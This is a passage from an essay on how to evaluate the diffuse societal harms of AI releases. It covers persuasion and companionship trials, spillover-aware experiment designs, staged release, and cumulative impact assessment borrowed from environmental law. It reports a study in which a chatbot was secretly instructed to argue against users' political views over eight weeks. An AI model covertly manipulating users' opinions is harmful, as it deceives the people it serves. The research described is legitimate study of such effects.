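A simulation of how content spreads is seriously flawed if its agents vary too little. A small minority of people account for most exposure to fake news, so a population of moderate, similar agents leaves out the people who matter most. Running all the agents on one language model makes this worse because they share its errors. If the model is wrong about how readily people share a frightening clip, every agent will be wrong in the same way, however many agents there are. And a good match on survey answers doesn't show that agents would respond correctly to something new, such as a year of very convincing synthetic video.

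### Supply without adoption

A bulk test measures what a model would output, but people may not adopt it. Spiro checked whether the three models' shared errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but only as far as one would expect from people learning the truth over time.

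The study was too small to settle the matter, with about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has more reason to adopt its answers. Still, if a developer had measured the 0.77 correlation and assumed that people would adopt the models' errors, they would have predicted an effect that nobody has yet found among these forecasters.

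This estimate also depends on what the new model replaces. If it takes users from a nearly identical rival, the variety of what people read hardly changes. If it takes over work from forty newsletter editors who used to disagree, variety falls, even though the model's own test scores are the same in both cases.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that it is also hard to capture what people do with an output using automated tests. The newsletter editors might rewrite the chatbot's explanation, check it with the water company or stop asking.

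## Experiments on people, from the laboratory to staged release

Evaluators can find out what people do with a model's answers by including people in the test. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this over many conversations instead of one. The proposal is aimed at harms like dependence on a chatbot, which can grow over months without any single reply failing a safety test.

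They find three faults in current tests. Most tests cover a single exchange, treat all users as one typical user, and measure what a model can do instead of what happens to people. The last fault is a failure of construct validity, which means that a test doesn't measure what evaluators think it measures. A grader may label a reply manipulative, but that doesn't show that it manipulated anyone.

Under this proposal, evaluators pick a realistic situation and write down the suspected chain of causes, from a property of the model to its behaviour to a change in the user. They then measure the change, for instance by giving people questionnaires about beliefs and mood or recording how well they make decisions. Such experiments are expensive, but evaluators may not have to repeat them for every model. Once an experiment has linked a pattern in the replies to a change in people, evaluators can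 use cheap automated tests to look for that pattern in later models. The link could weaken as people get used to AI, so evaluators would have to recheck it now and then.

Schwartz and colleagues sort effects into three orders: the immediate output, the longer-term consequences of people using the system, and broader changes in society. They say benchmarks assess only the first. They recommend field testing, in which ordinary people use a system in their usual way, to assess the second. They look to programme evaluation, which is used to study whether a policy worked, to assess the third.

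Neither proposal was designed mainly for diffuse harm. The harms that Ibrahim and colleagues classify fall on the user or on someone the user affects, such as a job applicant whom an employer rejects on a biased model's advice. Diffuse harm can fall on someone with no connection to any particular user, such as a person who films a real flood and isn't believed.

### One conversation against eight weeks

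The best evidence on whether short tests predict the effects of long use concerns persuasion, where AI does extremely well in short tests. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, collected 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems changed minds more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations to a charity. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

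But people in such experiments have persuasive conversations because researchers recruited them to do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a full chatbot service, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the service normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, after which people in one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation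 about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical amount said about basic income | 54 words per relevant conversation | 212 words |
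| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

Someone who had only the short test might have greatly overestimated the change in attitudes. Users in the covert group had an average of two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. If each had shifted attitudes as much as the open conversation did, and the effects had added up, attitudes would have moved by at least 0.7 standard deviations, about 20 times the shift that occurred.

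Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had already argued that a forecast must count two steps, because people have to receive a message before they can accept it:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received a persuasive message by 51 percentage points, and Velez and colleagues estimate the effect on those people at 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives roughly the 0.034 in the table. The gap between the two treatments is tenfold because half the people never got the message, which halved the average effect, and the message was about five times weaker for those who did.

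The weak effect is unsurprising given how AI persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage to the speed at which it supplies information. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, coached human experts were just as persuasive. A chatbot that inserts one remark about basic income into a conversation about rent loses most of that advantage. Repeating the remark didn't strengthen the effect either. Velez and colleagues compared users whose earlier conversations had offered many openings for persuasion with users whose conversations had offered few. The first group had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations, but their opinions shifted no more than the second group's.

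Part of the gap may also come from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last heard about basic income weeks earlier. In a side experiment, the chatbot praised social media to people the researchers had paid to discuss it. This shifted their attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations at first, but the effect had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later. The 21 points would presumably have shrunk too.

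The experiment made persuasion easier than in normal life in two ways. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics because only a third of the covert group had heard about basic income. But the experiment could also understate the effect, because participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, and because the researchers only instructed the model to persuade, whereas a company could train one to do it. Velez and colleagues point out that even a shift this small could matter in a close election.

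Others had suspected a gap of this kind. Simon (2026) argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. Tadepalli (2026) went further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, writing that superhuman persuasion in studies has not carried over to the world at all. The experiment supports a large gap, but the absence of visible cases is weaker evidence, because nobody could tell from an election result whether a chatbot had covertly moved it by one point.

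Developers can already count how often people raise a subject with their existing products. According to Velez and colleagues, Anthropic found that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Before releasing its next model, a developer could multiply rates like these by the effect measured in a short experiment to estimate the model's overall effect. The estimate would still be a guess if the new model changed what people talk about, or if the experiment used a stronger message than people would meet in practice.

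### Effects that need repetition

Short tests can also miss effects. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that act like friends. They varied the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The five settings ranged from cold and formal (−1) to extremely warm (+1). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one setting each, and the participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

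People rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet people who used the friendly versions were sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. They also became about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future than people who used the cold versions. After a single conversation, that difference was about 1 point and could have been chance. A company that tested only one session would therefore have found that the product was very appealing, but missed that its appeal faded and users' attachment grew.

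The model's friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. After four weeks, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between people who used the friendly and cold versions (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out a large average benefit or harm. The topic of conversation had a small effect: people assigned to talk about emotional and personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people assigned to talk about politics. A single conversation produced no such difference. A few people could still have done badly without changing these averages much. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more showed signs of dependency, meaning that the person wanted the model more while liking it less.

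Attachment peaked at the moderately friendly setting, +0.5, and was lower at the warmest one, so the dose-response relationship (how the size of an effect changes with the amount of exposure) was not a straight line. Testers often try an extreme version of a product as the presumed worst case, which here would have understated the harm from a milder version. The median model released in 2025 was fairly mild, at 0.28 on the same scale.

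*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this sort by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Loneliness fell slightly across the groups, but no group went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not say whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, was responsible. People who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have been a symptom of loneliness and dependence rather than a cause.

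Effects on how people treat a chatbot may appear sooner than effects on wellbeing. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice over five days. Those whose models used personal information about them came to seek advice and share information differently from the others.

A developer could run a similar trial for the flood footage. It might pay 2,000 volunteers to scroll through a feed every evening for a month, with the new model's clips mixed into half of the feeds. At the end, it would show everyone real and fake footage and ask what they believed. Using both kinds would distinguish people who had come to doubt real footage from those who had only become better at spotting fakes. Such a trial is feasible before release and would measure the doubt that comes from watching the clips, but not the doubt that comes from living among millions of other people who make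 and watch them.

### Why untreated people matter

An ordinary trial compares people who received a treatment with people who did not, and assumes that the treatment did not affect the second group. Diffuse harm breaks this assumption. If AI video makes a town's residents suspicious of real footage, the suspicion also reaches people who have never used an AI video app. Statisticians call this spillover or interference. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* explains that interference makes experiments much harder to design when people interact, as they do on any social network.

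Vaccine researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because vaccinating one person also protects the neighbours. The biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran precisely defined the resulting effects, and *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) sets out the comparisons behind them. Suppose trust in genuine footage averages 60 out of 100 in towns where nobody has an AI video tool. In similar towns where half the residents have it, trust averages 57 among users and 58 among non-users.

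| Effect | Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users and non-users in the same towns | 57 − 58 | −1 |
| Spillover | Non-users in those towns and residents of towns without the tool | 58 − 60 | −2 |
| Total | Users and residents of towns without the tool | 57 − 60 | −3 |
| Overall | All residents of the two kinds of town | 57.5 − 60 | −2.5 |

The total effect is the direct effect plus the spillover. The overall effect is the one that a government would care about, and it depends on coverage:

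overall effect = spillover + share of users × direct effect

Researchers who ran a trial inside one of the half-covered towns would find only the direct effect of −1. They would miss more than half of the overall harm even if they did everything correctly and recruited a million people. With the liar's dividend, they might find no effect even as the whole town grew more suspicious, because users and non-users both know that convincing fakes exist. The German newspaper experiment had the same limitation.

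To estimate all four effects, researchers randomise twice, first by place and then by person. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, which studied a French programme that helped educated young people find work. They assigned each of 235 local labour markets to offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, then drew lots among the job seekers in each place. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job than people outside it. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have stopped there and judged the programme a success. But the gains were temporary and came partly at the expense of job seekers who were left out, and the programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

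*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial in Honduras that used the same idea. The researchers randomly assigned each village a "dosage" of households to treat, then randomly chose the households. Their analysis allowed neighbours in a village to influence one another but assumed that villages did not. That assumption is plausible for advice a visitor gives a rural household, but much less so for a video that anyone in the country can watch a minute after someone posts it.

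For AI, varying the coverage could also reveal a threshold, such as the point at which a newsroom stops accepting viewers' footage. The threshold might appear as a sudden drop in trust between towns with 50% coverage and towns with 75%. Researchers could not find the threshold by comparing full coverage with none.

### How many people it would take

Small effects need very large experiments. A rule of thumb that Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, popularised gives the number of people in each of two groups:

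n = 16 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. With this many people, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula. Because the formula squares d, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

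| Effect to detect, in standard deviations | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | One openly persuasive conversation | About 120 |
| 0.05 | The fall in trust after the German newspaper's AI quiz | 6,400 |
| 0.034 | Eight weeks of covert argument | About 13,800 |
| 0.02 | A small diffuse harm | 40,000 |

An effect of 0.02 standard deviations can be worth finding in a large population. If half of a country's 50 million adults would say they trust real footage, a fall of that size is about one percentage point, or 500,000 people.

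Researchers need fewer people if they survey the same ones before and after, because most of the variation in trust comes from differences between people that existed at the start. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the 40,000 to 7,600. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison, far fewer than the table requires, but their margin of error was less than half what the plain formula implies, most likely because they adjusted for earlier answers. Even so, they barely detected the covert effect.

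Randomising towns instead of people has the opposite effect on the sample. Residents of one town read the same local news and know one another, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 people from all over the country. If m is the number surveyed in each town and ρ is the correlation between residents' answers, researchers have to multiply the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

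With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 11, so each group needs about 440,000 people across 440 towns instead of 40,000 people. Surveying more residents in each town hardly helps, because something other than the AI tool may raise or lower trust across a whole town. With 10,000 people per town, the study would still need 404 towns per group, and the number can never fall below 400 (the original 40,000 multiplied by 0.01). Baseline surveys would reduce these figures too, but the study would still be far larger than a company's usual testing before a release.

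### Staged release as an experiment

A company can't easily pay for 880 towns, but it is about to change the whole country anyway. In a staged release, it gives the system to some groups before others, so that researchers can compare them. The design straddles the boundary of pre-deployment evaluation, since the first groups get a real product while everyone else is still waiting. It would go roughly like this:

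1. The company and outside researchers divide the market into regions and survey trust in each one, so that they have a baseline.
2. They publish the outcomes they will measure and the results that would make them pause or withdraw the model.
3. They draw lots for the order in which regions get the model, and hold some back until the end.
4. They survey users and non-users in every region on the same dates.
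5. They apply the published rule before each new region gets the model.

Drawing lots matters because a company free to choose would probably start where it expected the best reception. The outcomes need to be fixed in advance because researchers who measure twenty things can expect about one of them to look alarming or reassuring by chance. The stopping rule needs a stricter threshold for each check than the ordinary 5%, because checking accumulating data five times at 5% raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%.

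A vaccine trial during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 shows that such a design can work in an emergency. According to Halloran, whenever doctors confirmed a case, the trial team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. The team then randomly assigned this group, called a ring, to be vaccinated either immediately or 21 days later. From ten days after the assignment, nobody who got the vaccine in the immediate rings developed Ebola, while 16 people in the delayed rings did. The delayed rings were also due to receive the vaccine, so the trial did not withhold it from anyone for long.

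Three weeks were enough because Ebola appears quickly and a laboratory can confirm it. Trust may take years to change, and few companies would hold a product back from half their customers for that long. The comparison ends when the last region gets the model, so a six-month delay can reveal only effects that appear within six months.

The number of regions also limits what a study can detect. With ten regions, five early and five late, and the same correlation of 0.01, the formulas above imply that researchers could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.18 standard deviations. That is more than three times the fall in trust in the German experiment, and surveying millions of people in each region would not lower the threshold much. A real study might do better, because larger regions may resemble one another more closely than towns do and baselines would help. Even so, it could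 detect a sharp fall in trust long before a slow one.

Companies do release models in stages, but usually not as experiments. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners chosen for their work in cybersecurity, so comparing them with everyone else would reveal little about the model's effect on society. The trial by Fang and colleagues is closer to a test of social effects, since a developer helped to randomise people and measure their loneliness and contact with others. But it randomised individual volunteers rather than places, and nearly half already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week. Because ChatGPT had already been released, the trial could inform its design but not the decision to release it.

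### Consent, leaks and rivals

Researchers running trials on individuals could ask participants for consent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion to the trial by Fang and colleagues, states that OpenAI and MIT obtained approval from an ethics board and explicit, informed consent from participants. Kirk and colleagues also had consent, and monitored their participants continuously. But people who consent know about the experiment and may behave differently, perhaps by being more suspicious of a chatbot that might be trying to persuade them.

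In a staged release, users could agree to take part, but the non-users in an early region, whose trust is at stake, could not decline. A defender can answer that an ordinary release also exposes them without consent, along with everyone else, and that nobody measures the result. This answer is persuasive if the company would have released the model anyway, but much less so if the company releases it only because the experiment makes that look responsible.

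Leaks between regions are a bigger practical obstacle. If clips from the early regions reach feeds in the late regions and cause half as much harm there, the measured difference is half the true effect. The study would then need four times as many people to detect it, and researchers who didn't account for the leak would report half the actual harm. The liar's dividend could leak almost completely, because residents of the late regions would learn from a single national news story about the model that convincing fakes are now easy to make. People in every region would become more suspicious, and the researchers would find no difference between regions.

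Some products leak less than others. A chatbot's effect on its own users mostly stays with them, and a model that works in only one language affects readers of other languages less. Experiments on social media feeds also leak, since people talk to friends who see a different feed. A company could reduce leaks by staging its release by language or country instead of by town, but it would have fewer units to compare.

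Rival products change what the experiment measures. If residents of the late regions can already make similar videos with a competitor's model, the difference between regions shows only what this release adds to the products already available. That is the right quantity for a decision about one release. But five companies could each run a perfect staged release and find almost no effect, because the other four products are available everywhere. All five could honestly report that their model did little harm while trust fell across the country. To detect that fall, the companies would have to coordinate their releases, or researchers would have to fall back on following people over time without random assignment.

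None of this works for an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. The developer can't limit it to certain regions, and a stopping rule is useless once thousands of people have copies. The developer could first run a staged release through its own website and publish the files afterwards, although people may use the model differently once they can remove its safeguards. Open weights make other experiments easier. Kirk and colleagues needed access to a model's internal activity to build their dial for friendliness, so they used Llama 3.1, whose files Meta had published.

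## Cumulative effects assessment, borrowed from environmental law

Environmental regulators have faced a version of the five companies' problem for half a century. Ten factories on a river can together kill its fish even if each discharges too little to harm them on its own. Cumulative effects assessment is the part of environmental review that tries to prevent this, by judging a project together with everything else that affects the same river.

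Cumulative effects assessment grew out of environmental impact assessment, a study of what a proposed mine, motorway or housing estate would do to its surroundings. The United States introduced the practice with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), and at least 180 countries now require some form of it (Nelson and Shirley, 2022, *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*). Officials decide whether a project needs a study and what the study should cover. The company behind the project usually predicts the effects, members of the public comment, and an authority decides whether to approve the project. Under NEPA, an agency can approve a project that it expects to do serious damage, provided it has studied the damage first.

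An ordinary assessment treats other people's activities as background. Suppose the trout in a river need at least 5 milligrams of oxygen per litre of water, the river has 5.6, and each new factory would lower the level by 0.2. Four applicants could each truthfully report a drop of about 4%, but together they would lower the level to 4.8, which is too little for the trout. An assessor has to list the other factories and add up their effects to find this out.

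The International Association for Impact Assessment's *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management* condenses the many national versions of the procedure into six steps. With the setting of boundaries as a step of its own, there are seven:

1. Choose what to protect, such as the trout.
2. Set boundaries in space and time, such as the whole river from 1980 to 2040.
3. Establish a baseline, meaning the past and present condition of the thing protected and any trend in it.
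4. List the other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions that affect it.
5. Estimate the joint effect, including any interactions.
6. Compare the result with a limit, or otherwise judge whether it is significant.
7. Decide who will reduce the harm and how, then monitor what happens.

### One video model, assessed this way

A government could require such an assessment from the developer of the model in the flood story, with public confidence in authentic video as the thing to protect.

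| Step | What the assessor would do | What is available | What would be hard to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing protected | Measure the share of genuine clips that people accept as genuine when fakes are mixed in | Tests of this kind from earlier experiments | Agreement that this is the right measure |
| Boundaries | Cover one country, from before cheap video generators until three years after release | Release dates of earlier models | A border that online video respects |
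| Baseline | Survey a representative sample before release | A new survey, at modest cost | Comparable answers from before the generators spread |
| Other actions | List rival generators, platforms' recommendation rules, public warnings about fakes and politicians' false denials | Products already on sale | Rivals' usage figures and unannounced plans |
| Joint effect | Predict confidence with all of these acting together | Experiments on individual viewers | How the effects combine across a society |
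| Limit | Compare the prediction with a minimum | Survey evidence on how people use video | An agreed minimum, like those for air and water quality |
| Mitigation and monitoring | Add marks of origin, restrict some features, repeat the survey | The developer's own records | A rule for dividing responsibility among companies |

Suppose people now accept 70% of genuine clips. The assessor predicts that products already on sale will lower this by 4 percentage points over three years, that the new model will lower it by 1, and that people who combine the new model with a rival's voice generator will lower it by 1 more. An assessment of the new model alone would show a fall from 70% to 69%. The cumulative prediction is 64%, so if the country had set a minimum of 65%, the release would help to breach it.

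All the figures are invented for illustration. The 4 points are the hardest to replace with a real estimate, because the assessor needs to know how hundreds of millions of clips affect everyone, and experiments measure how a few clips affect one viewer.

The limit is harder to set for AI, because no experiment can show how much confidence in video a country needs the way a biologist can show how much oxygen trout need. Some loss of confidence is also reasonable if more videos are fake. Nelson and Shirley report that courts have sometimes managed without a fixed limit by treating even a small addition to an already degraded environment as significant. Under that rule, nearly every AI release would count as significant once confidence had fallen far enough.

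Secrecy makes the list of other actions incomplete. A planning office can usually show an assessor the other factories that have applied for permits, but AI companies rarely announce a model long before they release it. Environmental assessors face a milder version of this problem. Olagunju, Appiah and colleagues report in *Cumulative effects assessment requirements in selected developed and developing countries* that developers in Britain may be unwilling to share non-public information when business is difficult.

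Nelson (2025), in *Information*, argues that laws on cumulative harm should make people produce the information regulators need, instead of relying on whatever already exists. She wants regulators to cover lawful activities, unlawful ones, unregulated ones, and background changes that nobody can attribute to anyone. For synthetic video, these might be ordinary use of licensed products, use that breaks their terms, models that people run on their own computers, and the long decline of trust in institutions. A government could require companies to report, in a common format, how many videos their models make. Nelson expects contributors to a problem to resist sharing such data, and AI companies probably would.

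### How the method performs in its own field

Many countries have adopted the idea. Nelson and Shirley found provisions on cumulative effects in 113 of the 186 national assessment laws they identified, or 61%, and treaties with such provisions bind another 30 countries. But the laws differ on basic points. Some don't mention future projects, and some refer only to synergistic effects, which could leave out harms that simply add up.

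Cumulative effects assessment is much weaker in practice than in law. Olagunju and colleagues reviewed eight countries and found that each lacked some of the expertise or institutions the method needs. They describe Canadian practice as "at best deficient", although Canadian law has required cumulative assessment since 1995. Nigeria's law covers every development, public or private, and consultants and officials there produce thousands of assessment reports a year, but Olagunju and colleagues found no sign that sound cumulative assessments influence the decisions.

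The method can still decide a case. In 2017, residents near Christchurch, New Zealand, appealed against a proposed gravel quarry. The Environment Court refused consent, mainly because the new quarry and the existing ones would together affect local people significantly. Fifteen years earlier, New Zealand's Court of Appeal had interpreted the same statute to exclude the effects of other activities, so the residents won partly because judges had changed how they read the law.

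The quarry decision also raises a question of fairness, because it stopped the newcomer even though the existing quarries had presumably caused most of the disturbance. A similar rule for AI could block a small company's first video model without restricting its larger rivals. A regulator could avoid this by imposing duties on everyone who contributes to the harm, such as a duty to mark all synthetic video, including video from models already on sale.

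AI developers have better examples to copy. The assessors of Tilbury2, a port project in England, lacked the information for a numerical estimate, so they made a qualitative one and had outsiders review it. The authority that examined the project considered this reasonable and proportionate. In Australia, an independent scientific committee reviews companies' assessments of how coal seam gas projects and large coal mines will affect water. A developer could likewise describe how its model might reduce confidence in video, without giving a figure that isn't credible, and let an outside committee criticise the description.

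### Moving baselines and small projects

In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal. Each generation therefore underestimates the long-term decline.

The same could happen with AI releases. Suppose five models come out in turn, and each lowers the share of genuine clips that people accept by 2 points, from 80% to 70% in total. If each developer uses a survey taken just before its own release as the baseline, all five will report a fall of 2 points, and none will report the total fall of 10. Developers already use a moving baseline when they compare a model's test results with its predecessor's. That is a sensible way to check whether a safeguard has improved, but it can't show how much the world has changed since the first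 model.

A fixed baseline would solve this, but someone has to choose the year. Nelson and Shirley give the example of choosing between an ecosystem's condition before colonisation and its condition just before a project. They regard the choice as a value judgement that assessors should make openly. For video, no year is obviously right. In 2015, for example, people may have been too trusting, since skilled studios could already fake footage.

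Small projects often escape cumulative assessment, although they usually make up most of what officials review. In Ghana, for example, large projects such as farms of more than 40 hectares may get one, but small projects don't. A thousand farms of 39 hectares could clear 39,000 hectares without anyone studying the total effect. Companies can also divide a large project into smaller ones. In Mexico, the developers of a liquefied gas terminal at Manzanillo submitted the terminal, a railway diversion and a 300-kilometre pipeline as three projects. The authorities approved each one without weighing their combined effects.

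AI rules have similar gaps. For example, a specialised video model might not reach the EU's computing threshold. A company could also release a video generator, a voice generator and an editing app separately, each with clean test results, and leave its customers to combine them.

The usual remedy is strategic assessment, in which a government studies a whole plan, industry or region before it considers individual projects. Brazil, for example, assesses an entire geological basin before companies get environmental licences to explore for oil in parts of it. For AI, a government might assess synthetic video as a whole every two years. It would run the surveys, collect usage figures from every company, and set a limit if it could agree on one. A developer would then only have to estimate what its own model would add, which it is much better placed to know.

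Strategic assessment has a mixed record too. Nigeria added a legal requirement for it in 2017, but nobody there had completed a strategic assessment when Olagunju and colleagues wrote. The approach works for oil in Brazil because the government decides which parts of a basin to open to drilling. AI has no equivalent central decision, since no government chooses how many video models the world will have.

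### The reversal in the United States

The United States, which invented environmental assessment, recently abandoned its government-wide rules on cumulative effects. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) never used the term. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that advises on the law, introduced it in guidelines in 1973 and then included it in binding regulations that required agencies to consider "individually minor but collectively significant actions". According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the first Trump administration narrowed the definition of effects in 2020, and the Biden administration restored cumulative impacts to it in 2022.

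The regulations rested on a 1977 executive order by President Carter, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The next month, the council's chief of staff reminded agencies in a memorandum, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), that the statute does not mention cumulative effects. She added that they must consider reasonably foreseeable effects, whether or not anyone calls them cumulative. The Conservation Law Foundation (2025), an environmental group, took her to be suggesting that agencies stop considering cumulative effects, despite decades of court rulings that required it. Her wording is milder than that, but she also told agencies to put efficiency and certainty above other policy aims, which gave them a reason to read the memorandum as the foundation did.

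In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The federal board that approved the line had produced a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court rejected the study because it did not fully analyse the extra drilling that the railway might encourage in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse the appeals court. Writing for five of them in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Justice Kavanaugh (2025) held that NEPA did not require the board to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway. He gave particular weight to the board's lack of power to regulate those projects.

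Agencies can still choose to assess cumulative effects after the ruling. Kavanaugh told courts to defer to agencies on whether to analyse the effects of other projects, as SCOTUSblog reported. A project's own effects may also count even if they appear later or far away. In September 2025 Scarlett, by then the council's chairman, replaced her earlier memorandum with non-binding guidance of the same title. It advises agencies that they need not analyse other projects separate in time or place, and that if they do, they should explain where they set the limits of that analysis.

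The council removed its regulations in April 2025 under an interim rule and made the removal final on 8 January 2026. It received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and none changed its view that it had no authority to keep the regulations without Carter's order. Agencies must still obey NEPA itself, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2026). Court decisions and agencies' own binding rules also still apply, according to Behimer and Courchesne's *NEPA Without CEQ*, though many agencies have been rewriting those rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Council on Environmental Quality Rescinds NEPA Regulations* (2025) warned that agencies might interpret the law in increasingly different ways, and noted that Congress could write the removed requirements into statute.

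The requirement to consider cumulative effects was less secure than its age suggested. Agencies had followed the regulations for more than forty years, but the regulations were gone within three months after one president cancelled another's order. A similar duty for AI companies would probably last longer in a statute that named cumulative effects. Even then, judges might let regulators decide how far to trace those effects. Kavanaugh's reasoning would also fit an AI developer, which has no more control over its rivals' models than the railway board had over oil wells.

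Supporters of the reversal reasonably complain about delay. The board approved the railway in December 2021, and construction had not begun when the court ruled almost three and a half years later. An AI developer would have replaced its model several times in that period. A cumulative assessment of each release would therefore have to be quick, which is another reason for a government to do most of the work in advance.

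### Impact assessment for algorithms

Researchers and governments have adapted ordinary impact assessment to software. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed that public agencies assess automated decision systems before using them, partly on the model of environmental review. Canada requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire about such a system before putting it into service. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the higher levels bring stricter duties, such as having a person make the final decision.

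Each questionnaire covers only one system, so it has the same weakness as an ordinary environmental assessment. Ten departments could each use software that occasionally delays a payment by a week and honestly report a low impact, yet a family that depends on several of those payments might miss its rent.

Christofi (2023), in *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights*, examines this problem in surveillance. A city may install traffic cameras, crowd sensors and smart street lights as separate projects, each with a limited effect on privacy, but residents are exposed to all of them. Christofi looks to environmental law for ways to assess such projects together. Her case is easier to assess than the flood footage in one respect, because a city government approves or buys much of the equipment and can list it.

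Šucha's comparison of AI with environmental exposures also implies that a regulator should monitor a population's total contact with AI as well as assess each product. This monitoring would first have to establish whether the effects he describes exist.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) criticise the whole approach. They argue that people construct an "impact" when they decide which harms to count, how to measure them and who must answer for them. Companies may therefore choose measures that are convenient for them but remote from what people suffer. For example, a developer could report the share of forbidden videos that get past its filters as its model's impact on public information, and lower that share every year without affecting whether anyone believes a real flood video.

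Metcalf and colleagues recommend improving assessment by keeping the measures as close as possible to the actual harms, and by involving affected communities and several kinds of expert in choosing them. Nelson and Shirley's work suggests that cumulative assessment can also help by requiring people to state their baseline and their standard of significance, so others can see and dispute those choices. That helps only if the others have a real chance to take part, and people who have suffered a diffuse harm often don't know it.

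The survey of confidence in genuine clips is also a construct of this kind. Residents of a town that floods might care less about the percentage than about how quickly the emergency services act on a video someone sends. An assessor could measure that delay, which would be much closer to the harm. But the delay would also depend on staffing, weather and road conditions, so it would be harder to tell how much of it was due to AI.

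## Epidemiology of weak and widespread exposures

If the emergency services did become slower to act on flood videos, someone would still have to work out how much of the delay was due to AI. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, often face this kind of problem because many of the exposures they study barely raise any one person's risk.

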